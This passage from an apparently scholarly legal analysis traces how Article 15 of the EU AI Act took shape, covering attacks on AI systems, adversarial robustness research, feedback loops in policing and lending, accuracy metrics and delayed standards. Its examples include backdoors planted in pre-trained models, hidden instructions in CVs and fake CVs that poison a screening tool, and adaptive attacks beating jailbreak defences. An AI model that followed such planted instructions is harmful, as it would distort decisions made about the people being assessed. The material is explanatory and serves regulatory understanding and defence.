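| Model flaws: an attacker exploits weaknesses in the mathematical procedures by which the model learns | "Model flaws", with no explanation |

The first two items would appear on almost any list of attacks on machine learning. "Model flaws" is a much less common name for a category, so its presence in both lists is unlikely to be a coincidence. Both lists also leave out attacks that extract information, although the expert group had named model leakage in 2019. Hamon and colleagues discussed such attacks in a separate section on protecting data, so someone who copied only the three headings would have missed them.

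The drafters may have taken the categories from the research centre, but their explanation of adversarial examples seems to come from elsewhere. The Commission described them as "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake". OpenAI had used nearly the same words in a 2017 blog post, *Attacking Machine Learning with Adversarial Examples*, and other writers had repeated them widely.

A drafting note citing the report beside this clause would confirm the link, as would an earlier version of the clause that still contained the report's explanation of model flaws, or a statement from one of the officials involved. A general citation in another Commission document would show only that officials knew of the report. They very probably did, since it was written for policymakers in the same institution, although it carries a notice at the front that it does not imply a Commission policy position.

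If the report was the source, it explains why Article 15 lists flaws alongside attacks. The report was describing how an attacker exploits a flaw. Its example was a model with a design known to be sensitive to noise, which an attacker could fool by adding noise. The drafters would then have kept the report's heading but left out its explanation. A court would still have to start from the words of the article, which could also cover a flaw that nobody has exploited.

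### What the Parliament's industry committee added

All the later additions to the list came from the European Parliament, and they first appeared in the industry committee's opinion of 14 June 2022:

| Version | What attackers may try to alter | Weaknesses peculiar to AI | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | Use or performance | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | Prevent and control |
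| Industry committee, June 2022 | Use, behaviour, outputs or performance | Adds model poisoning through pre-trained components, "model evasion" and confidentiality attacks | Adds detect, respond to and resolve |
| Council position, December 2022 | Unchanged from the proposal | Unchanged from the proposal | Unchanged from the proposal |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | As in the committee's opinion | As in the committee's opinion | As in the committee's opinion |
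| The Act, June 2024 | Use, outputs or performance | As in the Parliament's position | As in the Parliament's position |

The governments showed little interest in this paragraph. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) repeats the Commission's three items, although the Council rewrote many other parts of the text. A year later the European Parliament adopted the committee's wording, and nearly all of it remained after the negotiations.

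The committee gave no reasons for these amendments. Eva Maydell, who led its work on the Act, called for "high but realistic standards" on robustness and cybersecurity in her introduction, but did not discuss particular attacks. The wording of the amendments may have come from her, another member, their staff or an outside organisation.

Adding model poisoning filled a gap in the Commission's text. Hamon and colleagues had included it under data poisoning, because training a large model is so expensive that developers often reuse someone else's, and an attacker could hide a backdoor in it. ENISA had also singled out the supply chain as an important problem. But the Commission defined data poisoning as manipulation of the training dataset. The company with the CV-screening tool never sees the dataset behind its supplier's language model, so it could have argued that the clause did not cover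 tampering with that model. The committee's reference to "pre-trained components" makes this argument much harder to make.

"Model evasion" added only a second name for adversarial examples, one that security researchers often use.

Confidentiality attacks are a different kind of threat because the attacker wants to learn something, not change what the system does. Hamon and colleagues mention researchers who recovered credit card numbers from a language model built for autocompletion. An attacker might also extract an applicant's home address from a CV-screening model trained on old applications. The opening sentence of paragraph 5 covers attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, so confidentiality attacks do not fit it. They would fit even less well under robustness, since a model can leak addresses while ranking every applicant correctly. They fit under cybersecurity because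 security specialists have long counted confidentiality among their aims.

The committee also wanted the recital to mention confidentiality attacks. Recital 76, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, instead mentions "membership inference", a narrower example that appeared in neither the Commission's recital nor the committee's. In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a classifier was trained only on photographs of cancer patients, discovering that a neighbour's photograph was among them would reveal the neighbour's illness.

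The new verbs "detect", "respond to" and "resolve" extended the duty beyond prevention. They are terms from incident management, in which a company assumes that some attacks will succeed and prepares to deal with them. If applicants start hiding instructions in their CVs, the provider may need a way to detect this and correct the rankings, as well as a filter to block it in future. The whole sentence still applies only "where appropriate".

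The committee also wanted developers to follow the principle of "security by design and by default" and ENISA to be involved when new cybersecurity problems emerged, but neither passage is in the final Article 15. The negotiators also deleted a phrase about flaws "which could lead to harmful decision-making". If that phrase had applied to the whole list, it would have fit poorly with confidentiality attacks, which can do harm without affecting any decision.

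### What researchers knew about defending a model

When the Commission proposed a duty to resist adversarial examples, researchers had spent more than seven years trying to build models that resisted them, with limited success.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used a program to search for a very small change that would produce a wrong answer. They found one for every image they tried, whether the network recognised handwritten digits or photographs. One photograph network labelled a series of altered pictures, including one of a school bus, as ostriches.

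In one experiment, researchers divided 60,000 images of digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Images altered to fool one network often fooled a network trained on the other half. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on their own model, and a second model is a poor backup against such attacks.

The most successful defence was to train the model on attacks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set this out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as a problem with two parts:

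min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no pixel in δ exceeds ε

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part searches for the change δ that makes the answer as wrong as possible without altering any pixel by more than ε. The outer part then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those altered images. Training repeats the two steps many times, so the model learns from attacks on its current version.

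They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A normally trained network classified 95.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly but only 3.5% of the attacked ones. Training on attacked photographs raised accuracy on them to 45.8%, still less than half, and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 87.3%.

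The loss of ordinary accuracy matters when a law requires robustness. If protecting the skin-cancer classifier reduced its accuracy by the same amount, about 80 more patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong answer, and the attack might never happen. The industry committee knew of the problem and proposed a sentence in Recital 50 asking users to make sure that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy did not harm minorities. The sentence is not in the adopted recital, and users would have had difficulty following it because the developer makes the trade-off during training.

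Many other defences turned out to be much weaker than their inventors believed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Attackers usually follow the model's gradients, which measure how each small change to the input would affect the answer. Seven of the nine defences made the gradients useless or misleading but left the model's mistakes in place. Attacks designed to get round this defeated one of the seven partly and six completely, reducing accuracy to below 10% for each of the six. The method of Madry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on disrupting gradients, and it performed about as well as they had reported.

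Hamon and colleagues described the same contest between attackers and defenders. They gave the example of distillation, a defence that other researchers had broken and then improved, and expected the process to continue. The Commission's scientists had thus explained, more than a year before the proposal, that no reliable solution existed.

Progress since then has been slow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% on the CIFAR-10 test, against a stronger set of attacks than the one used in 2017. They predicted that larger models and more data would raise the figure to about 90% at most. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some of the attacks change a tiny picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

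The same pattern has recurred with language models. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of the defences. A company that had added such a defence to its CV-screening tool could have shown an authority excellent test results and still been vulnerable to an applicant who studied the defence.

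These defences are so weak that paragraph 5 is workable only because it requires solutions to be just "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", a limit that was already in the 2021 proposal. This lets a provider protect a system in ways other than improving the model, for example by checking who submits photographs. It also leaves unclear how effective the protection must be, and few patients would be reassured by either 46% or 74%.

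### One field or two

Nolte and colleagues object that the Act divides a subject that machine-learning researchers study as one field, called robustness. Hamon and colleagues, whose work is the likely source of the Commission's list, did not make this division either. Under "reliability", they wrote that a model's malfunctions can arise naturally or because an adversary provokes them.

Some technical evidence supports keeping the two together. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors caused by attacks and errors caused by ordinary image damage are signs of the same weakness. If a model makes even occasional mistakes when random noise is added to a picture, some very small change will usually fool it too. They recommended that new defences against attacks also be tested on ordinary damage, using benchmarks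 like the one by Hendrycks and Dietterich. A provider that gives one problem to its security team and the other to its data scientists could easily miss this connection.

However, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that models that coped well with artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often did little or no better on naturally different photographs. Training the skin-cancer classifier on attacks may therefore not improve its performance at the clinic with the new camera. Even if the two weaknesses have a common cause, a provider cannot assume that one remedy will fix both.

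Nolte and colleagues' other objection concerns the Cybersecurity Act, which defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect networks, information systems and people from cyber threats. A cyber threat can be any "circumstance, event or action" that could cause damage or disruption, including an unintended one such as a flood in a server room. Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers only "unauthorised third parties", so the flood seems to fall under robustness in the AI Act but under cybersecurity in the Cybersecurity Act. This is awkward because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as evidence of compliance with Article 15.

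The conflict is less serious if paragraph 5 does not define cybersecurity. Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, a term the AI Act does not define. A court could give the term its broad meaning from the Cybersecurity Act and treat paragraph 5 as a set of more specific duties about attackers. The flood would then fall under both robustness and cybersecurity, but this would do little harm because the provider needs a backup server in either case.

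The best argument for the split is that attackers search for weaknesses and accidents do not. Suppose one in every 10,000 slight variations of a particular photograph fools the skin-cancer classifier. A patient who sends in one photograph will almost never be affected. Someone who tries 10,000 random variations has about a 63% chance of finding one that works. If the clinic limits each account to 100 photographs, the chance falls to about 1%. The limit doesn't correct any of the model's mistakes, and it would be useless against a new camera, but it is a sensible security measure. (A more skilled attacker would use a few well-chosen queries to build an approximate copy of the model and then practise on the copy, so the provider could not rely on the limit alone.)

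Accidents and attacks need different tests and follow-up. A provider can estimate the risk of accidents from a representative sample of the conditions it expects, but a good score against attacks is no longer reliable once somebody finds a better attack. An attacker may also be trying the same attack on other customers, which makes warnings and quick repairs more valuable. These are good reasons for separate duties, but if separate teams handle them, they should still compare their results.

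The split works badly in cases that depend on who caused the problem. The applicant who hides an instruction in a CV has permission to upload it, so the provider might argue that he is not an "unauthorised" third party. The better answer is that nobody authorised him to change the ranking. A doctor who alters a photograph so that an insurer will pay for a removal is harder to place, because she works for the clinic that uses the system and may not be a third party at all. CISPA had told the expert group in 2019 that the group's draft lacked protection against insiders. If paragraph 5 does not apply to the doctor, the provider's duty would have to come from paragraph 4, and her deliberate deception would have to count as an error, a fault or an inconsistency.

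## The clause on feedback loops

The last sentence of Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which the outputs of a system that is still learning affect the data it learns from. The expert group's guidelines contain no such rule, and ALTAI's only questions about systems that are still learning concern oversight and control. The group's warning about malicious data concerned sabotage, whereas a feedback loop can do harm even when no one acts maliciously.

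### A rule from the article on data

The first public draft of the Act to contain the clause is the European Commission's leaked *Regulation on a European approach for artificial intelligence* (2021). Tech Monitor dated that text to January 2021, three months before the official proposal. The draft required developers of systems that continue to "learn" to address "possibly biased outputs due to feedback loops". The clause was in Article 8, on data sets, and the draft's article on robustness did not mention feedback loops.

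The second half of the sentence in Article 8 banned any change to a learning system that its provider had not "pre-determined" at the pre-sale assessment. Taken literally, this would have stopped a CV-screening tool from learning to value a new qualification unless its provider had planned for that kind of change. A year earlier, the Joint Research Centre had raised the related question of whether a learning system's certificate should expire.

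In the official proposal, the Commission moved the first half of the sentence to Article 15 and left out the ban. Providers only had to describe pre-determined changes in the instructions for use and the technical documentation.

It is unclear why the Commission moved the clause or where it found the idea. Researchers had been publishing on feedback loops since at least 2016, so the drafters could have come across the idea in many places. The study of feedback loops by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency came out only in December 2022, too late to be the source.

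### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts each have 10 crimes a day. Police have recorded 55 past crimes in the first district and 50 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Every morning a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, where the officers find and record 5 of that day's 10 crimes. Nobody records any crimes in the other district.

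| Days | Records, first district | Records, second district | First district's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 50 | 52% |
| 10 | 105 | 50 | 68% |
| 20 | 155 | 50 | 76% |
| 30 | 205 | 50 | 80% |

Each district had 300 crimes that month, but according to the records the first has about four times as much crime as the second. All 150 new entries are true, but the program goes wrong because it treats the crimes police found as if they were all the crimes that happened. More data usually corrects a chance difference, but here every new day of data makes the error larger.

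The police could break the loop by sending the patrol to the second district on 10 of the 30 days and counting the visits. The records would still be misleading, at 155 and 100. But the officers would have found 5 crimes per visit in both districts, so the program could work out that the districts are alike. The drawback is that the patrol must sometimes go where the program does not expect the most crime.

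### How the wording changed

| Version | What it covers | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | Possibly biased outputs due to outputs "used as an input for future operations" | Ensure that they are "duly addressed with appropriate mitigation measures" |
| Council presidency draft, January 2022 | The same, but with outputs "influencing" an input | Unchanged |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Possibly biased outputs "influencing input for future operations", and malicious manipulation of inputs used in learning | Unchanged |
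| The Act, June 2024 | Possibly biased outputs "influencing input for future operations" | "Eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk, and duly address any such loops |

France, which chaired the Council in early 2022, proposed changing "used as" to "influencing". In a note to the other governments, published by the Council of the European Union, it explained that the clause should also cover the "indirect effects" of feedback loops. The Commission's wording suited a skin-cancer classifier that retrains itself on its own diagnoses, because its output is its later input. The wording suited the patrol program badly because, as in most loops that involve people, the effect is indirect. The program outputs a destination, which affects the crime records it takes as input only through the officers' work.

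The European Parliament also used "influencing", and its shorter sentence reversed cause and effect. In the 2021 proposal the loop causes the bias, but in the later versions the biased outputs feed the loop. Read strictly, the new wording might miss a loop that starts from an unbiased output. The word "possibly" makes this reading hard to defend, since a developer cannot know in advance which outputs will be biased. The Parliament was probably only tidying a clumsy sentence that used "outputs" twice.

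Its addition on "malicious manipulation of inputs used in learning during operation" is the closest any version came to the expert group's warning about self-learning systems. For example, if a CV-screening tool learns from recruiters' choices, a company that sells training courses could submit hundreds of impressive fake CVs, all listing its course, until the tool learned to favour anyone who had taken it.

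The adopted text omits this passage, probably because paragraph 5 already deals with data poisoning. Applications that arrive one by one become training data as soon as the tool learns from them, so a provider would have a weak case for arguing that they fall outside paragraph 5's "training data set". Removing the passage also kept deliberate attacks out of the robustness paragraph.

The phrase "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" was in neither the January 2022 draft nor the Parliament's position, so it must come from the Council's later work or the final negotiations. The Commission had used similar words in Article 9 of its 2021 proposal, on risk management, which required the "elimination or reduction of risks as far as possible" through design, followed by mitigation of the remaining risks. The adopted clause on feedback loops has the same two steps in the same order, so someone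 probably copied them from Article 9. The Parliament had wanted Article 9 to say "as far as technically feasible" instead, which is slight evidence that the phrase came from the Council.

Under the earlier wording, the developer of the patrol program could have left the loop in place and recommended that a senior officer review the destinations every week. Under the adopted wording, the developer must first try to remove the loop through design, for example by planning visits to both districts and adjusting for the number of visits. The officer's review then deals with whatever remains of the loop. The legislators did not say how much must remain before a provider is in breach.

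### What researchers had shown by 2021

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran a published policing algorithm on records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but the recorded crimes were concentrated in a few mostly non-white and poorer neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent police to those neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then simulated what would happen if police recorded extra crimes wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm predicted crime with greater confidence in the places it had already selected.

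*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explained the effect with a model based on coloured balls in an urn. For the two districts, the urn starts with 55 red balls and 50 blue ones. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. If the ball is red, the patrol goes to the first district, and if it is blue, the patrol goes to the second. The patrol then adds 5 balls of the same colour for the crimes it finds there.

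The records do not even out, even though this patrol visits both districts. The share of red balls settles at a level that depends on chance in the early draws, and in about two-thirds of cases that level is between 42% and 63%. If officers find even slightly more crime per visit in one district, that district's share gradually approaches 100%.

Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but don't remove it. Their remedy was to give less weight to crimes found in heavily patrolled districts. This would not help the program in the first example, because it never sends patrols to the second district and so has no new records from there to weight more heavily.

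Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied a different problem in *Performative Prediction*. In the patrol example crime itself stays the same and only the records change, whereas a "performative" prediction changes the thing it predicts. They described a developer who repeatedly retrains a model on the data that its previous version produced:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average of L(θ, z), with z drawn from D(θ(now))

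Here θ(now) is the model in use, D(θ(now)) is the data that results from using it, and L is again the loss, this time on a data point z. They proved that, for loss functions with suitable mathematical properties, this process settles down if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model.

One example is a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky. Suppose that 5% of a group would default at the ordinary rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the default rate because of the higher interest. The bank predicts 5%, and 7% default. It retrains its model and predicts 7%, and then 7.8% default. The figures eventually settle at about 8.3%. The forecast is then correct, but 3.3 of the 8.3 points exist only because of it. If each predicted point added more than one real point, the figures would keep growing.

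Nothing shows that the Act's drafters had read these three papers. But they had a rough idea of what the papers described, since the leaked draft linked feedback loops to biased outputs and to systems that keep learning after they are sold.

### The Fundamental Rights Agency's simulation

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises the EU institutions, simulated a fully automated program for sending out police patrols. Its *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) gives three causes of the feedback loops that resulted. First, victims and witnesses report few crimes, and reporting rates vary with people's ethnicity, age and gender, among other things. Second, some crimes are easier to record than others. People report a stolen car to claim the insurance money, while fraud is harder to detect. Third, officers may be more watchful in areas they believe to be dangerous, and so find more crime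 there.

The third cause was the learning method. Loops ran out of control sooner when nothing stopped a machine-learning model from overreacting to small differences in the data. The program in the two-district example is an extreme case, since it treats 55 against 50 as decisive.

The agency acknowledged that a simple simulation "cannot reflect reality and all its complexities", in a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The study is good evidence that ordinary flaws in police data can start a feedback loop, but it does not measure how often this happens in practice.

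FRA wanted the Act to require both providers and users to assess such systems regularly. This makes sense because the user's actions are part of the loop. The police decide where patrols go and what officers write down, but Article 15 is addressed to the company that built the program.

FRA's report came out on 8 December 2022 (Pingen, 2023, *FRA Report on Use of AI in Predictive Policing and Offensive Speech*). The governments had agreed on their position two days earlier, so only the Parliament and the final negotiators could still use the report. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed that developers examine their data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". It put this in Article 10, on data, which succeeded the article where the leaked draft had first placed feedback loops. The proposal's timing and its concern with discrimination fit FRA's report,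 but no document connects the two.

### Models that do not keep learning

Nolte and colleagues take the words "continue to learn" in Article 15(4) to mean online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as new data arrive. They point out that fixed models can also be part of a feedback loop, because their outputs can change the world around them.

The patrol program shows how awkward the limit is. It follows one rule, which is to go where the records are higher, and that rule never changes. Only the records do. Its developer could argue that it doesn't learn, although it produces a textbook feedback loop. (It might also escape Article 15 for another reason, because the high-risk uses in law enforcement mostly concern predictions about people, not places.)

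The bank is a harder case. Suppose its staff retrain the model by hand each January and install the new version. The loop is the same as in a model that updates itself every night, only slower. If the clause covered only automatic updates, a company could avoid it by having an employee start the training. A court could prevent this by reading "continue to learn" to include planned retraining, since the article does not specify who must start the learning. FRA's definition would cover the bank, because it includes any case in which a system's predictions influence the data used to update it. Perdomo and colleagues also analysed retraining in rounds, which a clause limited to automatic updates would not cover.

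The limit probably exists because product law normally deals with products that stay as they were when someone assessed them, and a learning model, unlike a fixed one, does not. The leaked draft's ban on unplanned changes suggests that the drafters were thinking about this problem when they wrote the clause, but this is only an inference.

Nolte and colleagues reply that fixed models are not exempt, because a feedback loop can reduce the accuracy that Article 15(1) requires of every high-risk system. This argument works well for some loops. Suppose applicants discover that a fixed CV-screening tool favours the phrase "team leader". A year later, half of all CVs contain it, so the tool's rankings are much less accurate and its provider may be in breach of Article 15(1).

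It works less well for the other two examples. The patrol program predicts every day that police will record more crime in the first district, and it is right on all 30 days. Its error would show up only if someone compared its predictions with a source it does not influence, such as a survey of crime victims. Even that would not help with the bank's forecast of 8.3%, which is correct every year. Article 15(1) therefore covers loops that make a system visibly worse, but it can easily miss loops in which the system's predictions appear correct.

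Article 10 fills part of this gap. The adopted version kept the Parliament's phrase about outputs that influence later inputs, and it is not limited to systems that "continue to learn". When the bank's staff prepare the data for January's retraining, they should therefore check whether last year's forecasts have distorted it. The rule is of little use for a model that nobody retrains, because there is no new training data to examine.

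### Why a rule about bias is under robustness

The clause looks out of place partly because the Commission wrote it for a different article. But there were reasons to move it. The article on data in the leaked draft mainly covered the data sets that developers prepare before a sale. A feedback loop develops afterwards, and Article 15 covers the whole lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues also note that feedback loops can cause distribution shift, which machine-learning researchers study as a robustness problem. The CVs with "team leader" in them are an example. But Nolte and colleagues add that most work on biased outputs in feedback loops comes from fairness research, which is traditionally a separate field.

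The word "biased" can also mean two things. Statisticians would call the patrol records biased because they are wrong in a consistent direction, whoever lives in the two districts. For lawyers, bias usually means discrimination, as might be the case if most people in the first district were immigrants. FRA's study used the second meaning, and the leaked draft seems to have done the same, since a neighbouring paragraph concerned biases that could become "the source of discriminatory impacts". The clause was then moved next to the text on errors, faults and inconsistencies, where the statistical meaning is at least as natural. The move may therefore have widened the clause, so that a provider must deal with a loop that sends too many patrols to a district even if no protected group is affected.

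The new position also has a disadvantage, because finding out whether a loop discriminates requires knowing whom it affects. FRA wrote that users of AI systems may need to collect data on protected characteristics such as ethnic origin, and it pointed to Article 10(5), which allows such sensitive data to be used to detect bias under strict conditions. A provider that leaves feedback loops to its robustness engineers may give them only accuracy figures. The engineers could then discover that the first district receives too many patrols without learning that most of the people stopped there belong to one ethnic group.

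## Accuracy levels, benchmarks and standards

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, so someone has to decide what to measure, how to measure it and which result is good enough. The expert group, the Commission and the Parliament each worked on part of this problem, but none of them specified a numerical level in a text.

### Accuracy gets a label

In the accuracy passage of the 2019 guidelines, the expert group called for an "explicit and well-formed development and evaluation process". It considered high accuracy especially important for systems that directly affect human lives, but it didn't specify a level. The group also suggested "quality of service indicators" to give a basic idea of whether developers had tested a system with safety and security in mind. These could include measures of how developers had trained and tested the algorithms, as well as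 ordinary software metrics such as performance, reliability and maintainability. This left developers a very wide choice, including metrics unrelated to accuracy. For example, a good maintainability score means that engineers can repair a hospital's software easily, but it doesn't measure how many cancers the software misses.

The Commission was more specific about what buyers should know. In the White Paper it wanted them to be told a system's expected level of accuracy, and in the 2021 proposal it required providers to declare accuracy levels and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. Article 15(3) keeps the proposal's wording. The Parliament had wanted to add that the language must be clear and free of misleading statements, but the negotiators moved this to Recital 74, which only urges providers to communicate clearly.

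Article 15 contains no matching duty for robustness. Article 13 partly makes up for this by requiring the instructions to state the level of robustness that the provider tested for, but it mentions metrics only for accuracy. Under Annex IV, providers must record their robustness metrics in the technical documentation, which authorities can demand but customers normally never see. The hospital that buys the skin-cancer classifier will therefore read that the classifier gets 95% of photographs right and how the manufacturer calculated this figure, but it may read only that the manufacturer tested robustness under varied lighting.

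No document explains the difference. It goes back at least to the Commission's White Paper, whose list of information for buyers included accuracy but not robustness. The drafters may simply have found accuracy easier to express as a number. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 also does not clarify what role accuracy plays in measuring robustness. A provider could measure robustness as accuracy on altered data or as the accuracy a system loses when the data change, and these two methods can rank the same models in opposite orders.

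### Models C and D

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two skin-cancer classifiers. It tests both on normal photographs and on copies altered to imitate poor light and cheap cameras, much as researchers did with ImageNet.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on normal photographs | 95% | 80% |
| Correct on altered photographs | 75% | 65% |
| Percentage points lost | 20 | 15 |
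| Share of normal accuracy kept | 79% | 81% |
| Mistakes on altered photographs, compared with normal ones | 5 times as many | 1.75 times as many |

Model D loses less accuracy than model C, keeps a larger share of its accuracy and has a smaller increase in mistakes, so it is more robust by all three measures. But it is less accurate on both sets of photographs. For every 1,000 altered photographs, D gets 350 wrong and C gets 250 wrong, so a hospital that chose D for its robustness would make 100 more mistakes in the conditions it was worried about.

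The loss of accuracy is still useful to C's developers. The 20-point drop shows that their model depends on something that changes with the light or the camera, which they may be able to fix. For the hospital, the two accuracy figures are more useful than any single robustness score calculated from them.

Even the two figures can be misleading. Suppose C gets 90% of the dark photographs right, 75% of the blurred ones and 60% of those with a red tint. The average is 75%, but the clinic whose new camera makes skin look redder should expect 60%. A provider could also raise the average without misreporting any results, by adding a few mild alterations to the test.

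The number of photographs also affects how reliable the comparison is. If the hospital tested each model on a different set of 100 altered photographs, the difference of 10 points between C and D would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so D might be the better model. With 1,000 photographs each, the margin falls to about 4 points. Without rules on such details, two providers can declare the same figure after very different tests.

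### The Parliament's metrology amendment

The 2021 proposal had no provision on how to measure accuracy or robustness, and the Council did not add one in its position of December 2022. The Parliament introduced the provision that became Article 15(2).

In its June 2022 opinion, which also extended the list of attacks, the industry committee called for the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national representatives, to bring together metrology and benchmarking authorities and issue non-binding guidance on measurement. The opinion does not name the member who proposed this amendment.

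A year later, the full Parliament included the idea in *Artificial intelligence act*, its amendments of 14 June 2023, and gave the task to a new AI Office. In a recital, the Parliament argued that standards organisations already existed to write standards, but someone also had to coordinate how to measure whether AI systems met them. In a separate article, it wanted the office and the benchmarking authorities to develop guidance and testing capabilities together.

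This was a sensible division of work. National metrology institutes, such as PTB in Germany and LNE in France, specialise in problems like estimating the margin of error in the hospital's test. They also check that two laboratories measuring the same thing get the same result. A standards committee can require a provider to test a classifier on altered photographs, but somebody has to collect the photographs, decide how strong the alterations should be and keep part of the set secret so that developers cannot train on it.

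| Version | Declaring accuracy | Measuring accuracy and robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | Levels and metrics in the instructions for use | Nothing |
| Council position, December 2022 | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Adds a duty to use clear language that does not mislead | The AI Office brings authorities together and issues non-binding guidance |
| The Act, June 2024 | As in the 2021 proposal | The Commission encourages benchmarks and measurement methodologies, "as appropriate" |

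The negotiators kept the opening words of the Parliament's paragraph but weakened the duty. The Parliament had named an office, told it whom to convene and specified what it should produce. Under the adopted text, the Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The Parliament had wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body, but the EU set it up as part of the Commission, so the negotiators had good reason to replace "AI Office" with "Commission". That doesn't explain why they also replaced a duty to issue guidance with a duty to encourage. They may have thought the guidance unnecessary because Article 96 already requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 15. The adopted paragraph is broader in one respect, since it also covers "any other relevant performance metrics".

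Recital 74 connects the paragraph to EU laws on measuring instruments such as shop scales. An inspector can test a scale with a one-kilogram weight because everyone agrees on what a kilogram is, but there is no agreed unit of robustness yet, and no standard set of altered photographs for testing classifiers.

Article 15(2) has no deadline, and a grant or a workshop might count as encouragement, so it would be hard to show that the Commission had failed to comply. It is unclear how much benchmarking work Article 15(2) had led to by early December 2026, or how far the Commission had got with its guidelines on Article 15, but the work on standards is much easier to follow.

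### Two missed deadlines

The Commission began preparing standards well before the Act was final. Its *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) is dated 5 December 2022, the day before the Council adopted its position. The Commission made the formal request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations with a joint technical committee on AI, with a deadline of 30 April 2025.

In an annex to its 2023 request, the Commission told the standards writers to understand accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. This is broader than the percentage of correct answers, which can be high even for a classifier that never finds a cancer, if few patients have one.

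CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. On 23 June 2025 the European Commission replaced its request for standards with one that reflected the adopted Act. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025), lists ten subjects for standards, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria".

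The new deadline for the standards was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work programme, so it could be on time and still arrive only about a week before the standards were due. They missed the deadline, and it seems unlikely that anyone had expected them to meet it.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small drafting group would finish six delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready in late 2026. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC kept the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and comment on a draft.

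The enquiry can delay a standard considerably. The first standard to go through it covered quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control its own work. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft received 1,288 comments and did not win enough support in the vote that ended in January 2026. CEN and CENELEC have since published the standard. In October 2026, European Parliament Research recorded it as the only published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, with the rest still in development.

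### What happened to prEN 18229-2

For a time, a single draft European standard (prEN), prEN 18229-2, covered both accuracy and robustness. It was part 2 of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework". In January 2026 the working group reviewed the last requests to reconsider the draft's text. ETUC reported in February that the draft was about to go to the Commission, the final step before the public enquiry.

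By July, prEN 18229-2 covered a different subject. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, gives its title as "Transparency", with logging as part 1 and human oversight as part 3. The data sheet's list of major standards has no part on accuracy or robustness.

Accuracy and robustness have since reappeared as separate parts. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards organisation, lists a project for "Part 4: Accuracy" that began on 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same starting date for "Part 5: Robustness". The committee evidently split the old draft and renumbered the parts, although neither page states this or gives a reason. Another DIN page still has the old title for part 2, "Accuracy and robustness", above a description of a standard on transparency. Anyone looking up prEN 18229-2 for robustness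 may now buy the wrong document.

When the two projects began in August, the committee presumably reused the text it had finished in January. But the new parts still have to go through the remaining stages, and the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the projects began. The Commission could extend or replace the request, as it did in 2025.

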